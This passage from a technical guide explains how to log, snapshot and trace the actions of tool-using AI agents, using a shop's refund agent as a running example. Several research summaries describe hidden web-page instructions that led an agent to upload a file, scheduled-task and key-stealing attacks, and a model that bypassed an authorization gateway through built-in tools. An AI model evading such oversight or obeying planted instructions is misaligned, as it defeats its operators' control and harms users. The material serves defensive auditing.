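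The *Tools* page says that clients should log tool usage for audit purposes, but it doesn't list any fields. MCP is phasing out its own logging feature, and the specification points developers to OpenTelemetry or to a program's standard error output instead. OpenTelemetry gives each span, its timed unit of work, a status of unset, OK or error. Unless developers add more detail, a policy refusal and a crashed payment service may both appear as "error". OpenTelemetry's standard software also exports a span only when the span ends, so a crash during a payment can lose it. A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can keep it for debugging and write the intent and outcome entries separately.

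The table compares the outcomes with the way MCP and Sharif's format represent them.

| Outcome | Shop's calls | In MCP traffic | In Sharif's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected as malformed | 4 | Either kind of error, or nothing if the harness rejects it | An error entry of the category "validation" |
| Refused by policy | 6 | Nothing if the harness refuses; no category of its own if the server does | "denied", with optional reason codes |
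| Declined by a person | 7 | Nothing | No value of its own |
| Error returned | 3 | Either kind of error | "failure" |
| Timed out, effect unknown | 12 | No reply and no standard code | "timeout", without a value for the effect |
| Succeeded | 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 | A complete result without the error flag | "success" |
| Retry | 7, after 6 | A new request identifier | No link to the earlier attempt |

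### Two draft field lists

Two proposals before the IETF list fields for agent logs. The older one is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft on identities and permissions under which an on-screen confirmation doesn't count as authorization. An IETF working group adopted it, and a version known as AIMS replaced it in September 2026. Its section 11 sets a minimum of seven items for every audit event. The other proposal is a format written by Sharif alone, with twelve mandatory fields and others for particular kinds of action.

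| Field | Kasselman and colleagues, section 11 | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Required | Required, with version |
| User the agent acts for | Required where there is one | No field |
| Tool | Required | Required for tool calls |
| Effect-setting arguments | Not listed | Hash only |
| Authorization decision | Required | Through the outcome; policy reference optional |
| Approver | Not listed | Optional, preferably a pseudonym or role |
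| Time and an identifier for matching entries | Required | Required |
| Outcome of the call | Not listed | Required, one of five values |
| Result | Not listed | Hash, in a separate response entry |
| What the model had read | Not listed | Optional hash of the input |
| Entry before execution | Not listed | Required for refusals and some high-risk actions |

The difference comes from each draft's purpose. Kasselman and colleagues write about access, so their list covers who asked for what, whether the server allowed it, the agent's risk state, and any later withdrawal of permission. A log with only these seven items would meet the minimum and show that the harness allowed the refund in call 12, but it could omit the amount and the timeout. Zhao points out that the list omits the call's arguments and notes that OWASP, a security organisation, asks for them in separate guidance.

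Sharif's sample session, a transfer of 500 pounds, shows what the other list leaves out. An auditor can see that a policy check came before the payment. The amount appears only in a field for the action's estimated cost, and the payee doesn't appear in readable form. The session has a response entry for an earlier sanctions check but not for the payment, so it also lacks a hash of the payment service's reply.

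Neither list is a standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, and Sharif's expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version appears. A third IETF draft proposes an architecture in which every participant writes its own audit records and passes along the context needed to connect them. An operator can borrow field names from these texts, but one that claims to comply with a draft should name the exact version.

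### Full text, hashes and secrets

Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect personal data. Developers who need the text must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. The aim is reasonable, but the ban shouldn't cover arguments that determine a call's effect, because a hashed amount can't be used to check the shop's 100 euro rule.

A hash also protects short values poorly. Anyone who knows the order number can compute the hash for each of the 20,000 possible amounts up to 200 euros and see which one matches. Sharif's sample session illustrates this, because the digits printed as the hash of the payment's parameters are the first digits of the hash of "2", presumably a placeholder. A keyed hash prevents such guessing by mixing in a secret, but an outside reader then needs the secret to check the hash.

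Length and sensitivity are a good guide to what belongs in the entry. The shop should write amounts, order numbers and currencies in full. Email texts, photographs and long tool results can go into a separate store, with a hash in the entry, so that the shop can later delete a customer's message without rewriting the log. The hash is useful only while a copy of the content survives, because nobody can recover the content from the hash alone.

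Recipients are harder to record, since an email address is personal data but also determines who receives the message. The shop could write a customer number in the entry and keep the addresses in a separate list with tighter access. That list would include old addresses, because a customer may change theirs before the dispute. The shop can treat the approver field the same way. Sharif prefers a pseudonym or a role to a real name, but a role such as "support staff" would not let an auditor check that two approvals came from different people. An individual pseudonym such as "staff-17" would, if the shop keeps a list of which person each pseudonym refers to.

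Passwords, access keys and login tokens should never enter the log. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing security advice to record a token's identifier or hash instead of the token. The harness has to remove secrets before the entry reaches storage, and it has to check results and error messages as well as arguments, since a tool may print a key when it fails. If the harness leaves a short note that it removed an access key, the reader will know why the text has a gap.

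MCP has a related feature that lets a server have chosen arguments copied into a request's headers, where a proxy can read them without opening the message. A refund tool could use this to show the amount to an independent recorder, in whole cents because the protocol doesn't accept decimals in copied arguments. The *Tools* page advises against copying passwords or personal data this way, since every system along the route can see the headers.

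### The model's explanations

Many models explain in text why they are about to make a call. This explanation is worth keeping because it may reveal a misunderstanding or repeat an instruction from a malicious email. Dai and colleagues label an agent's own words "narration" and do not count them as corroboration of what the agent did. If the model writes "the customer sent a photograph of the damage", the supporting evidence is the photograph or the tool call that retrieved it.

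Readers often confuse the two. In the same study, three AI models read run records, quoted the passages they based their answers on, and labelled each passage as corroborated or not. The shares they labelled corroborated were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher than a mechanical rule supported. In another test, the researchers made a harness insert into 14 records a sentence that the model had never produced. One AI reader, asked only what had happened, quoted the inserted sentence as the agent's own report every time.

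The log should therefore keep explanations in their own field, separate from results, and do the same with scores that a model assigns itself. Sharif's format has optional fields for the agent's confidence and its estimate of an action's risk. The confidence of 0.97 in the sample payment is part of the agent's own account of the action.

### Sampling

Monitoring systems often save money by storing only a fraction of what they observe, which works for measuring average response times. But if the shop kept one session in ten, it would have a 90% chance of having no record of the session in which customer D's refund timed out, and no claim about every refund in a month could count as supported. Keeping only sessions with errors doesn't help either, because a refund that nobody approved may complete without an error.

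Keeping fewer entries would also save little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes up to 2,000 bytes. At that size, a thousand daily sessions like the shop's would produce about 44 megabytes a day, or 16 gigabytes a year, before compression. Long texts and images take far more space, but the shop can store those for a shorter time or keep single copies of repeated texts. It should keep an intent and an outcome for every call.

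### When the harness cannot write to the log

Developers have to decide beforehand whether the agent may keep working if logging fails, for example because a disk fills up or the logging service stops responding. If the agent may continue, anyone who can break the log can also make it act without a record. If it has to stop, a logging fault also stops the complaints desk from working, which gives attackers an easy way to disrupt the shop.

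Sharif's rule for high-risk systems implies that a payment must not go out until its log entry exists. This suits the shop's refunds too, whether or not the law requires it, since a customer can usually wait an hour for 60 euros. Order lookups can continue for a while if the harness stores their entries locally and forwards them later. They shouldn't continue indefinitely, because lookups also expose customer data and the local copy is easier to lose or alter.

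Some agents do more harm by stopping than by acting without a record. If an agent controls the cooling in a warehouse full of medicine, its operator may prefer an unrecorded adjustment to spoiled stock. Such exceptions should be short, written down in advance and limited to named tools. The harness should raise an alarm when an exception begins, and the system the agent acts on should keep its own log.

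The log may also fail after the harness has written the intent and the payment service has paid the refund, but before the harness has written the outcome. Stopping at that point can't undo the refund, so the harness should save the outcome in local storage and block further refunds. Once the log works again, the harness should write the late entry with the time of the event and the time of writing.

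Sharif requires an entry documenting the gap when an agent resumes after a crash. If a session never closes, the format requires the monitoring system to add a closing entry with the outcome "failure". That word can mislead, since the last payment before the crash may have gone through. Before the agent takes on new work, the harness should list every intent with no recorded outcome and check the status of each with the payment service.

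## Recording the configuration the agent ran under

The sample entries for call 12 name a configuration, cfg-88, and a later reader will need to know what it contained. If a refund turns out to be wrong, the model may have misread the complaint, a developer may have told it to be generous, a manager may have raised the limit, or a vendor may have changed how one of the tools works. Different people would be responsible in each case, but the logged call could look the same. A configuration snapshot, a versioned copy of everything that shaped the agent's behaviour at the time, helps to tell these explanations apart.

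### Why the same request can lead to a different action

Some variation comes from the model itself. A language model usually draws each next word at random from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. Some current models don't accept this setting, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most likely candidate, but its answer can still vary. According to *AgentReplay* (2026), the hardware, the way a server groups incoming requests and the order in which it adds numbers in parallel all introduce small numerical differences, which can flip the choice between two close candidates. One changed word can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects every later step.

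However, when *ContractBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, repeated 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% gave the same result every time. Eight tasks, most of them dependent on timing, accounted for most of the variation. The test held the clock and the tools fixed, which a shop cannot do. Even so, if the shop's agent starts approving complaints that it used to reject, its developers should look for a changed configuration before they blame chance.

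### What the snapshot holds

| Part | Who controls it | How it can change unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The model's provider | An alias moves to a newer version, or the servers behind the name change |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | The shop's developers, or the provider and harness maker for defaults | A default changes where the shop set no value |
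| System instructions, the standing text the model receives before any request | The shop's developers and the harness maker | Someone edits the live text, or an update adds a line |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | Whoever runs each tool server | The server returns a new list at the next connection |
| Permission policy | The shop's managers | Someone edits a limit in a settings page |
| Approval rules | The shop and individual users | A user clicks "always allow" |
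| Memory and retrieved documents | The agent, and the staff who edit the documents | The agent saves a note, or someone rewrites the returns policy |
| Harness version | The harness maker | The harness updates itself |
| Container image, the package of system files and libraries in which the harness runs | The shop's developers and the libraries' authors | A label such as "latest" moves to a new build |

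The snapshot should contain the values in effect, including the defaults. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampling settings the developer requested and those the harness sent.

The harness should log the full model identifier, along with the name the provider returned in its reply. An alias is a short name that the provider can point at different versions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that the alias gpt-5.6 routes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and a log that holds only the alias would not show a later change of route. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes every Claude model identifier as fixed to one release, even the newer ones without a date. Anthropic can still repoint aliases for older models, and in 2025 it typically did so within a week of a new release. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, accepts aliases in its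 settings, so a team can use one without noticing.

An agent's configuration is harder to record when it includes tools run by other companies. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public registry where developers list MCP servers for others to install. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In another count, 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not notify existing users of such a move. The registry holds no tool definitions, so nobody can use it to look up a tool's earlier description.

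A narrower study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), followed the registry for 89 days and found less change. Only 8.6% of some 19,000 servers rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because Kraishan's 51.1% amounts to about a fifth of all registered servers and covers more kinds of change over a longer period. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would still miss too many rewritten descriptions, according to the 89-day study. A harness can avoid this problem by hashing the full tool list each time it connects.

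A tool may behave differently even if its hash still matches. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested 59 tools eleven times over eleven weeks, and 7 of them gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. They propose saving a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs and repeating the test later. This would work for the shop's order lookup, but it would work for the refund tool only if the payment service has a test mode. Comparing responses also cannot expose a tool that answers normally while copying data elsewhere.

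The harness version also doesn't determine which actions need approval. *AuthorityLens* (2026) audited a single revision of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and distinguished eight operating configurations: four approval modes, each with or without review by a model. The audit assumed that the harness remembered no earlier approvals. A user who clicks "always allow" changes the rules for later calls, so the snapshot also needs to include the list of saved approvals.

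Memory and retrieved documents can change with every call, so the snapshot can hold the rules for selecting them while the log records what was selected. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed software layer for running agents, keeps a list of stored items for each model call. The list gives each item's version, whether it reached the model and why or why not (it may have exceeded the space available, for example), and whether the software shortened it. In the shop's log, the field for what the model had read could point to such a list.

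### Building the manifest

A manifest is a short file that lists the parts of the configuration with a hash of each.

1. Export every part from the running harness, because the copies in the developers' repository may differ from what is live. Leave out passwords and access keys. Use a fixed order and format, since even an extra space changes the hash.
2. Hash each part and store it under its hash. The shop stores an unchanged part only once, however many snapshots include it.
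3. Write the manifest. A customer cannot hash a hosted model, so the manifest gives its exact identifier instead.
4. Hash the manifest and store it in the same way. Because it contains the other hashes, this one value identifies the whole configuration.
5. Write the manifest's hash into every log entry, in place of a label such as cfg-88, which someone could reuse.
6. When a part changes during a run, build a new manifest and log the change as an event, with both hashes, the person responsible and the time at which the harness began to use the new version.
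7. From time to time, pick an old entry and try to retrieve every part of its configuration.

The last step catches a common failure. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, rebuilt its prompts from templates and confirmed them against stored hashes, but it had not archived the exact source code for every run, so no single version of the code fully specifies all of its experiments. Parts of a configuration stored with a provider carry a similar risk. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompt objects, which developers store on OpenAI's servers. A developer who had logged only a prompt's identifier would need a separate copy of the text.

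### A refund limit that changes mid-session

Suppose that on 17 November the shop's manager raises the refund limit from 200 to 500 euros while the agent is working through complaints. This is the manifest before the change, with invented and shortened hashes:

```json
{"agent": "refund-agent",
 "model": "example-model-2026-08-20",
 "sampling": "19c4...",
 "instructions": "7d02...",
 "tools": "b3f9...",
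 "permissions": "52aa...",
 "approvals": "e610...",
 "context_rules": "0c7b...",
 "harness": "84d1...",
 "container": "f48d..."}
```

The manager edits only the permission policy. Its hash changes from 52aa to c83d, and the manifest's own hash therefore changes from a91e to 3f70. These are the relevant log entries:

| Entry | Time | What happened | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10:04 | The policy refuses 260 euros on order E | a91e |
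| 4 | 10:15 | The harness loads the new limit, saved by manager-03 | a91e to 3f70 |
| 7 | 10:22 | The policy allows 320 euros on order F, and the harness asks for approval | 3f70 |
| 8 | 10:25 | staff-17 approves | 3f70 |
| 9 | 10:25 | The payment service confirms the refund | 3f70 |

Without entry 4 and the hashes, a reader would see the harness refuse 260 euros and then allow 320 euros eighteen minutes later. They would naturally suspect that the limit had failed or that someone had got around it. The two manifests differ in one line, and the stored policies that line refers to show the old and new limits.

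The manifests also show that the instructions had the same hash before and after, and still limited the model to refunds of no more than 200 euros. The model's refund request for order F exceeded that limit, so the shop has a fault to investigate even though the policy allowed the payment.

The manager's note of the change could not replace these entries, because a harness may keep an old policy in memory until the next session, and several copies of the agent may load the new one at different times. If the rules change while a request waits for an approver, the harness should check the request again before paying and log the manifest in force at that moment.

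### Tracing a change after the fact

In 2025, the AI company xAI had to explain several changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Users could read the instructions, and in February users of the social network X spotted a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation (Fortune, 2025).

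On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and acknowledged that the change had bypassed code review. The explanation came nearly two days later, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The statement did not include the altered text or name the person who made the change, so outsiders could not check xAI's account.

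xAI then began to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but this did not help much in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code had fed outdated instructions into Grok for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand. A snapshot of the usual prompt file might have missed it too. A hash of the full text sent to the model would have changed when the update went live.

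Changes that a company makes on purpose can be just as hard to trace. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long a model thinks, from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model kept acting while losing track of why.
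- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. A later evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, which took more than a week to find. A log of model names would not have helped a customer much. But the harness sent the effort setting, the command to clear reasoning and the new instruction with its requests, so a record of those requests would have shown all three.

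Some changes leave no trace on the customer's side. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that served Claude in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A customer's snapshot would have been identical before and during these faults. The customer can keep the provider's identifier for each request, which may later help the provider work out which servers handled it.

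### Running the agent again

An investigator with a complete snapshot may want to rerun the agent to see whether it repeats the action. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, defines an "exact" replay as one with the same model weights, container image, data and environment. Even an exact replay can diverge from the original run if that run involved chance. In a later account of the recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), the "exact" mode no longer reruns the agent and only reports whether a run is eligible for replay.

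The shop does not have the weights of a hosted model, and providers eventually retire the models they host. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the dated version gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027. After that date, customers will not be able to rerun a session on that model.

Another kind of replay does not run the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) feeds the recorded model and tool responses back into the surrounding program, which should then reach the same state as before. This can show that the program's later steps follow from the recorded responses, but not whether the model would give those responses again.

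To test the model's behaviour, the investigator has to call the model again. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent uses the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools are simulated. The refund agent needs a controlled replay, because a live rerun could pay customers twice. The agent may also make requests that never occurred in the original session, so the simulation needs a rule for handling them.

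The result of a replay is best expressed as a rate, and *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often a replay matches the original action. If the agent asks for 320 euros in 3 of 50 reruns, the logged request is plausible under that configuration. If it never does, the log may still be correct, because the original request could have been rare. Reruns with and without a suspect instruction can show whether the instruction makes the action more likely, but not why the model acted as it did on 17 November.

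A configuration snapshot cannot replace the call log, since a 500 euro limit shows only what the agent could pay. The harness computes the manifest's hash, so a bug or deliberate tampering could make it log the old hash while it uses the new policy. If a separate policy service keeps its own record of when each policy version took effect, a reader can check the harness's entries against that record.

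### Documentation that stops at the model

An auditor checking whether the deployed agent is the documented one needs documentation that covers the same parts as the manifest. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft voluntary standard that NIST published in July as AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that screen its output. NIST left whole systems to future work because it considers documentation practices for them less mature.

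Of the nine parts in the table above, the draft covers only the model, so it leaves out the refund limit, among others. Even for the model, it requires less information than a snapshot needs. The information must be enough to identify the model, but a version identifier is only recommended, and only for models that outsiders can access. A cryptographic signature is optional.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, asked NIST for stronger guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Zhao proposed in a comment to NIST that developers document and version tool schemas together with the model. In the meantime, the shop can give an auditor the manifest and its stored parts as documentation of the system, and the auditor can compare the manifest's hash with the one in each log entry.

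## Joining the agent's record to the logs of the software it used

The call log and the configuration snapshot describe an action from the agent's side. For call 12, the agent's record ends at a timeout, but the payment service's log contains a 60-euro refund from the same afternoon. To conclude that call 12 issued that refund, a reader has to match entries from systems with different formats, account names and clocks. This is straightforward if the entries share a correlation identifier, the payment log distinguishes the agent from everyone else who issues refunds, and the reader knows how far apart the clocks are.

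### Identifiers that travel with the request

Operators of large websites follow a request through many services by attaching an identifier to it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, defines a header named `traceparent` for this purpose. The standard gives this example:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Value in the example | Meaning |
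|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The format of the header |
| Trace identifier | 0af7…319c | The whole operation, across all services |
| Parent identifier | b7ad…3331 | The caller's own step within that operation |
| Flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request |

The harness creates the trace identifier, preferably at random, and every service that handles the request passes it on. A service that does its own tracing replaces the parent identifier with one for its own step, so a reader can work out which service called which. If the harness uses one trace for the whole session, every call has the same trace identifier and only the parent identifiers distinguish them, so the harness should log both identifiers for each call.

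The header's 01 flag makes other services more likely to record the request but doesn't guarantee it, so the shop must separately arrange for its own services to log every refund. The header also doesn't prove who sent the request. W3C warns that a malicious caller can forge a trace identifier that matches another request's, so a reader should also check that the amount and order number match.

Many services also assign their own number to each request and return it in the reply. The harness can store this number in the outcome entry, and the service's support staff can search for it even if their company ignores trace headers. If the reply is lost, as in call 12, the harness doesn't receive the number. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) plans for responses to carry trace information too, but that information would also be lost with the response.

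An idempotency key doesn't have this weakness because the harness chooses it and writes it into the intent entry before sending anything. Retries reuse the key, so the gateway may log two requests with the same key while the payment service lists only one payment. The key identifies the refund, and the parent identifier distinguishes the attempts.

### Following the 60 euro refund

Call 12 went to the address payments.shop.example. Suppose this address belongs to a gateway, a program that the shop runs between the harness and an outside payment company. With a trace identifier added to the harness's intent entry, the logs might contain the following:

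| Log | Time in that log (UTC) | Identifiers | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent record, entry 21 | 14:20:05.120 | Key r-4471-12, trace 5be0… | Refund 60 euros on order D |
| Gateway | 14:20:05.190 | Key r-4471-12, trace 5be0… | Forwarded, no reply received |
| Payment service | 14:20:07.300 | Key r-4471-12, trace 91d4…, reference P-88213 | Request accepted |
| Agent record, entry 22 | 14:20:35.124 | Call r-4471-12 | Timed out, effect unknown |
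| Payment service | 14:20:36.400 | Reference P-88213 | 60 euros paid to customer D |

The trace identifier joins the agent record only to the gateway's log, because the payment company starts a new trace for requests from outside, which the standard allows as a privacy measure. The idempotency key appears in all three logs because the payment service needs it to recognise a retry. The payment itself carries only the service's reference, P-88213, so the reader uses the key to find that reference, then the reference to find the 60 euro payment.

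One detail still looks wrong. According to these times, the payment went out more than a second after the harness had given up.

### Where identifiers get lost

A service can lose a request's identifier and still work correctly. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 673 of 1,133 services behind a major short-video platform had at least one point where a request's context disappeared. In a typical case, a service queues a task without its trace identifier, and a worker later carries it out under a new trace. The user gets the right result and the software passes its tests, so nobody notices the gap until an investigator tries to follow the request.

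A log entry can lack a visible origin even when no identifier was lost. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls with no visible origin and found that only 15.6% belonged to a user's request and had lost their context. Another 53.3% came from work that no user had requested or that developers had deliberately detached. The researchers told these apart by replaying requests and comparing the service's activity with its activity when idle. They then repaired the code, and the share of calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20.12% to 8.55% over 112 days.

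If the payment company combines an afternoon's refunds into one bank transfer, the transfer has no single originating request. The log entry for the batch should list the identifier of every refund in it, because recording only one would attribute the whole sum to that refund.

Identifiers also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a team of five agents that each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. A reader could join them directly if the agents passed the trace identifier through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a company also can't assign an agent's costs to a business transaction if the identifier disappears at a handoff or an MCP call. A copy of the MCP traffic helps only partly because,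 as *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) points out, it provides evidence for each message, and a reader has to assemble the agent's steps from these.

### Whose name appears in the downstream log

If the refund agent and the complaints staff all use an account named "shop-api", the payment log can't show which of them issued a refund. The fourth email in Zhao's March case also remained unresolved because of a shared account. Giving the agent its own account fixes this, but the log then doesn't show which person or team it acted for.

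OAuth, a widely used system for granting programs limited access, offers a way to keep both names. Under its Token Exchange standard, published by the IETF in 2020, the harness can present the user's credential and its own to the authorization server. In return it receives a new credential that names both. If the refund agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, the credential can record the whole chain:

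```json
{"sub": "complaints-desk",
 "act": {"sub": "payout-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}}
```

The outer "sub" is the user, the first "act" is the agent now making the request, and the inner "act" is the agent that delegated the work. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the credential lists only the user and the agent's actions look like the user's own. The shop therefore has to choose delegation explicitly and check that the gateway logs every name in the chain. If an outside payment company accepts only one access key for the whole shop, the gateway's log is the only independent record of who asked. "complaints-desk" is a team account, so it can't identify an individual employee.

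Ordinary logs may not show who delegated authority to whom, even when every entry survives. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research in which different assignments of authority produced identical logs and traces. The paper proposes carrying the chain of delegation alongside the trace identifier.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ties each tool call to a particular human message. Users sign their messages with a secret key, and a gateway on a separate machine verifies the signature. By default, the gateway rejects messages with timestamps outside a 300-second window. Every tool call must then carry the identifier of the latest verified message in the session. An investigator can then trace a refund to a signed request, though it could be the wrong request if the user sent a new message while the agent was still working on an earlier one. The link also depends on the agent using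 the gateway. In tests with two agent runtimes that still had their own built-in tools, the model bypassed the gateway by using those tools for the sensitive action.

### Clocks that disagree

The times in the refund example suggest that the payment company sent the money 1.3 seconds after the harness stopped waiting. If so, a prompt cancellation might have prevented the payment. Before drawing that conclusion, an investigator should check the clocks, using a call that completed normally. Call 10, the refund of 75 euros, has four useful times:

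| Event | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the request | Harness | 14:17:40.000 |
| Payment service receives it | Payment service | 14:17:42.250 |
| Payment service sends the reply | Payment service | 14:17:42.350 |
| Harness receives the reply | Harness | 14:17:40.600 |

The request cannot arrive before the harness sends it, so the payment service's clock is at most 2.25 seconds ahead. The reply cannot leave after the harness receives it, so the clock is at least 1.75 seconds ahead. The midpoint gives an offset of 2 seconds, plus or minus 0.25 seconds. Computers that set their clocks over a network use the same calculation.

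Subtracting two seconds moves the payment from 14:20:36.4 to 14:20:34.4 on the harness's clock. Allowing for the uncertainty, it went out no later than 14:20:34.65, almost half a second before the timeout. The confirmation got lost, and cancelling the request at the timeout would have been too late to stop the payment.

An offset of a few seconds can also change the conclusion about whether approval came in time. In Zhao's case, the logs record the approval of email tx-19 only four seconds before its delivery. If the authorization server's clock had been five seconds slow, the approval would have come after the delivery, in breach of the policy. Clocks drift, so an operator should measure the offsets regularly and keep the measurements with the logs. An investigator can then use a measurement taken close to the disputed event.

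When two events are closer together than the uncertainty in their timestamps, the timestamps can't show which came first. Other facts sometimes can, such as the sequence numbers on entries from one writer, or the fact that a request must be sent before a service can receive it. In 1978 Leslie Lamport showed how to order events using such relations, without relying on clocks. His method leaves some pairs unordered, and a timeline should mark those pairs as undetermined.

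Time zones produce larger but more obvious errors. The timeout at 14:20 UTC occurred at 15:20 in Paris, and a time logged without its zone could be either UTC or Paris time. Local time can be ambiguous even when the zone is known. On 25 October 2026, when summer time ended, the hour between 2 and 3 a.m. occurred twice in Paris. Logging in UTC avoids both problems.

A timestamp may also record when an entry reached a central log instead of when the event happened. If the harness stored its entries locally during an outage, the timeout from 14:20 might arrive at 15:05. Sorting by arrival time would put it after a customer complaint from 14:50. A timeline should use the event time, but the arrival time is worth keeping because the central log sets it and the harness can't backdate it.

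### Matching without an identifier

If the payment service had not logged the key, the reader would have to search for a payment with the same amount and recipient at about the right time. The search should start when the harness sent the request, after correcting for any difference between the clocks, and continue past the timeout, because the payment company may have queued the refund. Here, 14:20 to 14:30 would be a reasonable window. A single payment of 60 euros to customer D in that window is probably the refund from call 12.

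The match becomes much weaker if the payment log hides the recipients. Suppose the shop sells a popular lamp for 60 euros and issues twenty other refunds of that amount at random times over a ten-hour day. A ten-minute window then has a 28% chance of containing at least one of them. Shortening the window to one minute reduces the chance to about 3%, but the search would miss any payment that spent five minutes in a queue.

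A false match can also look correct. If call 12 never reached the payment company, and an employee saw the timeout and refunded customer D by hand at 14:26, the search would find exactly one payment, with the right amount and recipient. The reader would then wrongly attribute it to the agent. Separate accounts for the agent and the staff would expose the mistake.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes software that links an agent's commands to the programs that ran on its computer. The software creates a link only if exactly one observed program fits the command. This worked when the competing programs were visible in the data. But when the researchers removed the true program and left a similar one, the software could link the command to the wrong program.

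The shop can adopt the cautious parts of this method. It should accept a match only if there is one candidate, match each payment to only one call, label the match as inferred, and record the fields and time window used. If two payments fit, it should leave the entry unresolved, even if one is closer in time to the call.

### Shell commands and operating-system events

Identifiers work best when each tool call has one external effect. Coding agents often run shell commands, which can start other programs, change many files and contact several servers. The harness logs each command as a single call, and a script run by the command may not pass on the call's trace identifier.

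*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent checking a bibliography. One logged action, a short piece of code, opened 35 connections to Crossref, a register of academic publications, to look up seven titles. In another example, a malicious script built for the paper uploads a user's private keys before doing its advertised job. The agent's log shows only that the script finished successfully, while the operating system's records show that it opened a key file and connected to an outside server.

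Researchers have built recorders that capture system calls, the requests through which programs open files, start other programs or use the network. Many use eBPF, a feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These recorders don't rely on the agent to report its own actions, but somebody still has to match the events they record to the model outputs that led to them.

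*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection by also capturing the agent's traffic with the model in unencrypted form. The software checks programs that the agent started for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and compares the file names, addresses and commands in the events with those in the response. In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions to send a system file to an outside server. The software condensed 521 events into 37 and linked the upload to the agent's visit to that page.

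A half-second time window misses effects that come later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent installs a scheduled task. An hour later, when the agent may have already exited, the operating system runs the task, which opens a connection to the attacker. The paper's recorder labels each exchange with the model and attaches that label to every file the agent writes. A program that later opens the file inherits the label, so an investigator can trace it back to the original exchange. The method traced this attack and another in which one session planted an instruction that a later session followed. Labels can also spread to unrelated programs, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

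*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't capture the model's text. An investigator could use its recorder to show that a later program read a file the agent had written, but would need the agent's record to find out why the agent wrote it.

| System | Measured slowdown | What the tests found | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% on three coding tasks | Connected a hidden instruction to an upload | Delayed effects and programs the agent didn't start |
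| AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% on three coding tasks | Traced two delayed attacks | Unknown rate of wrong or missing links |
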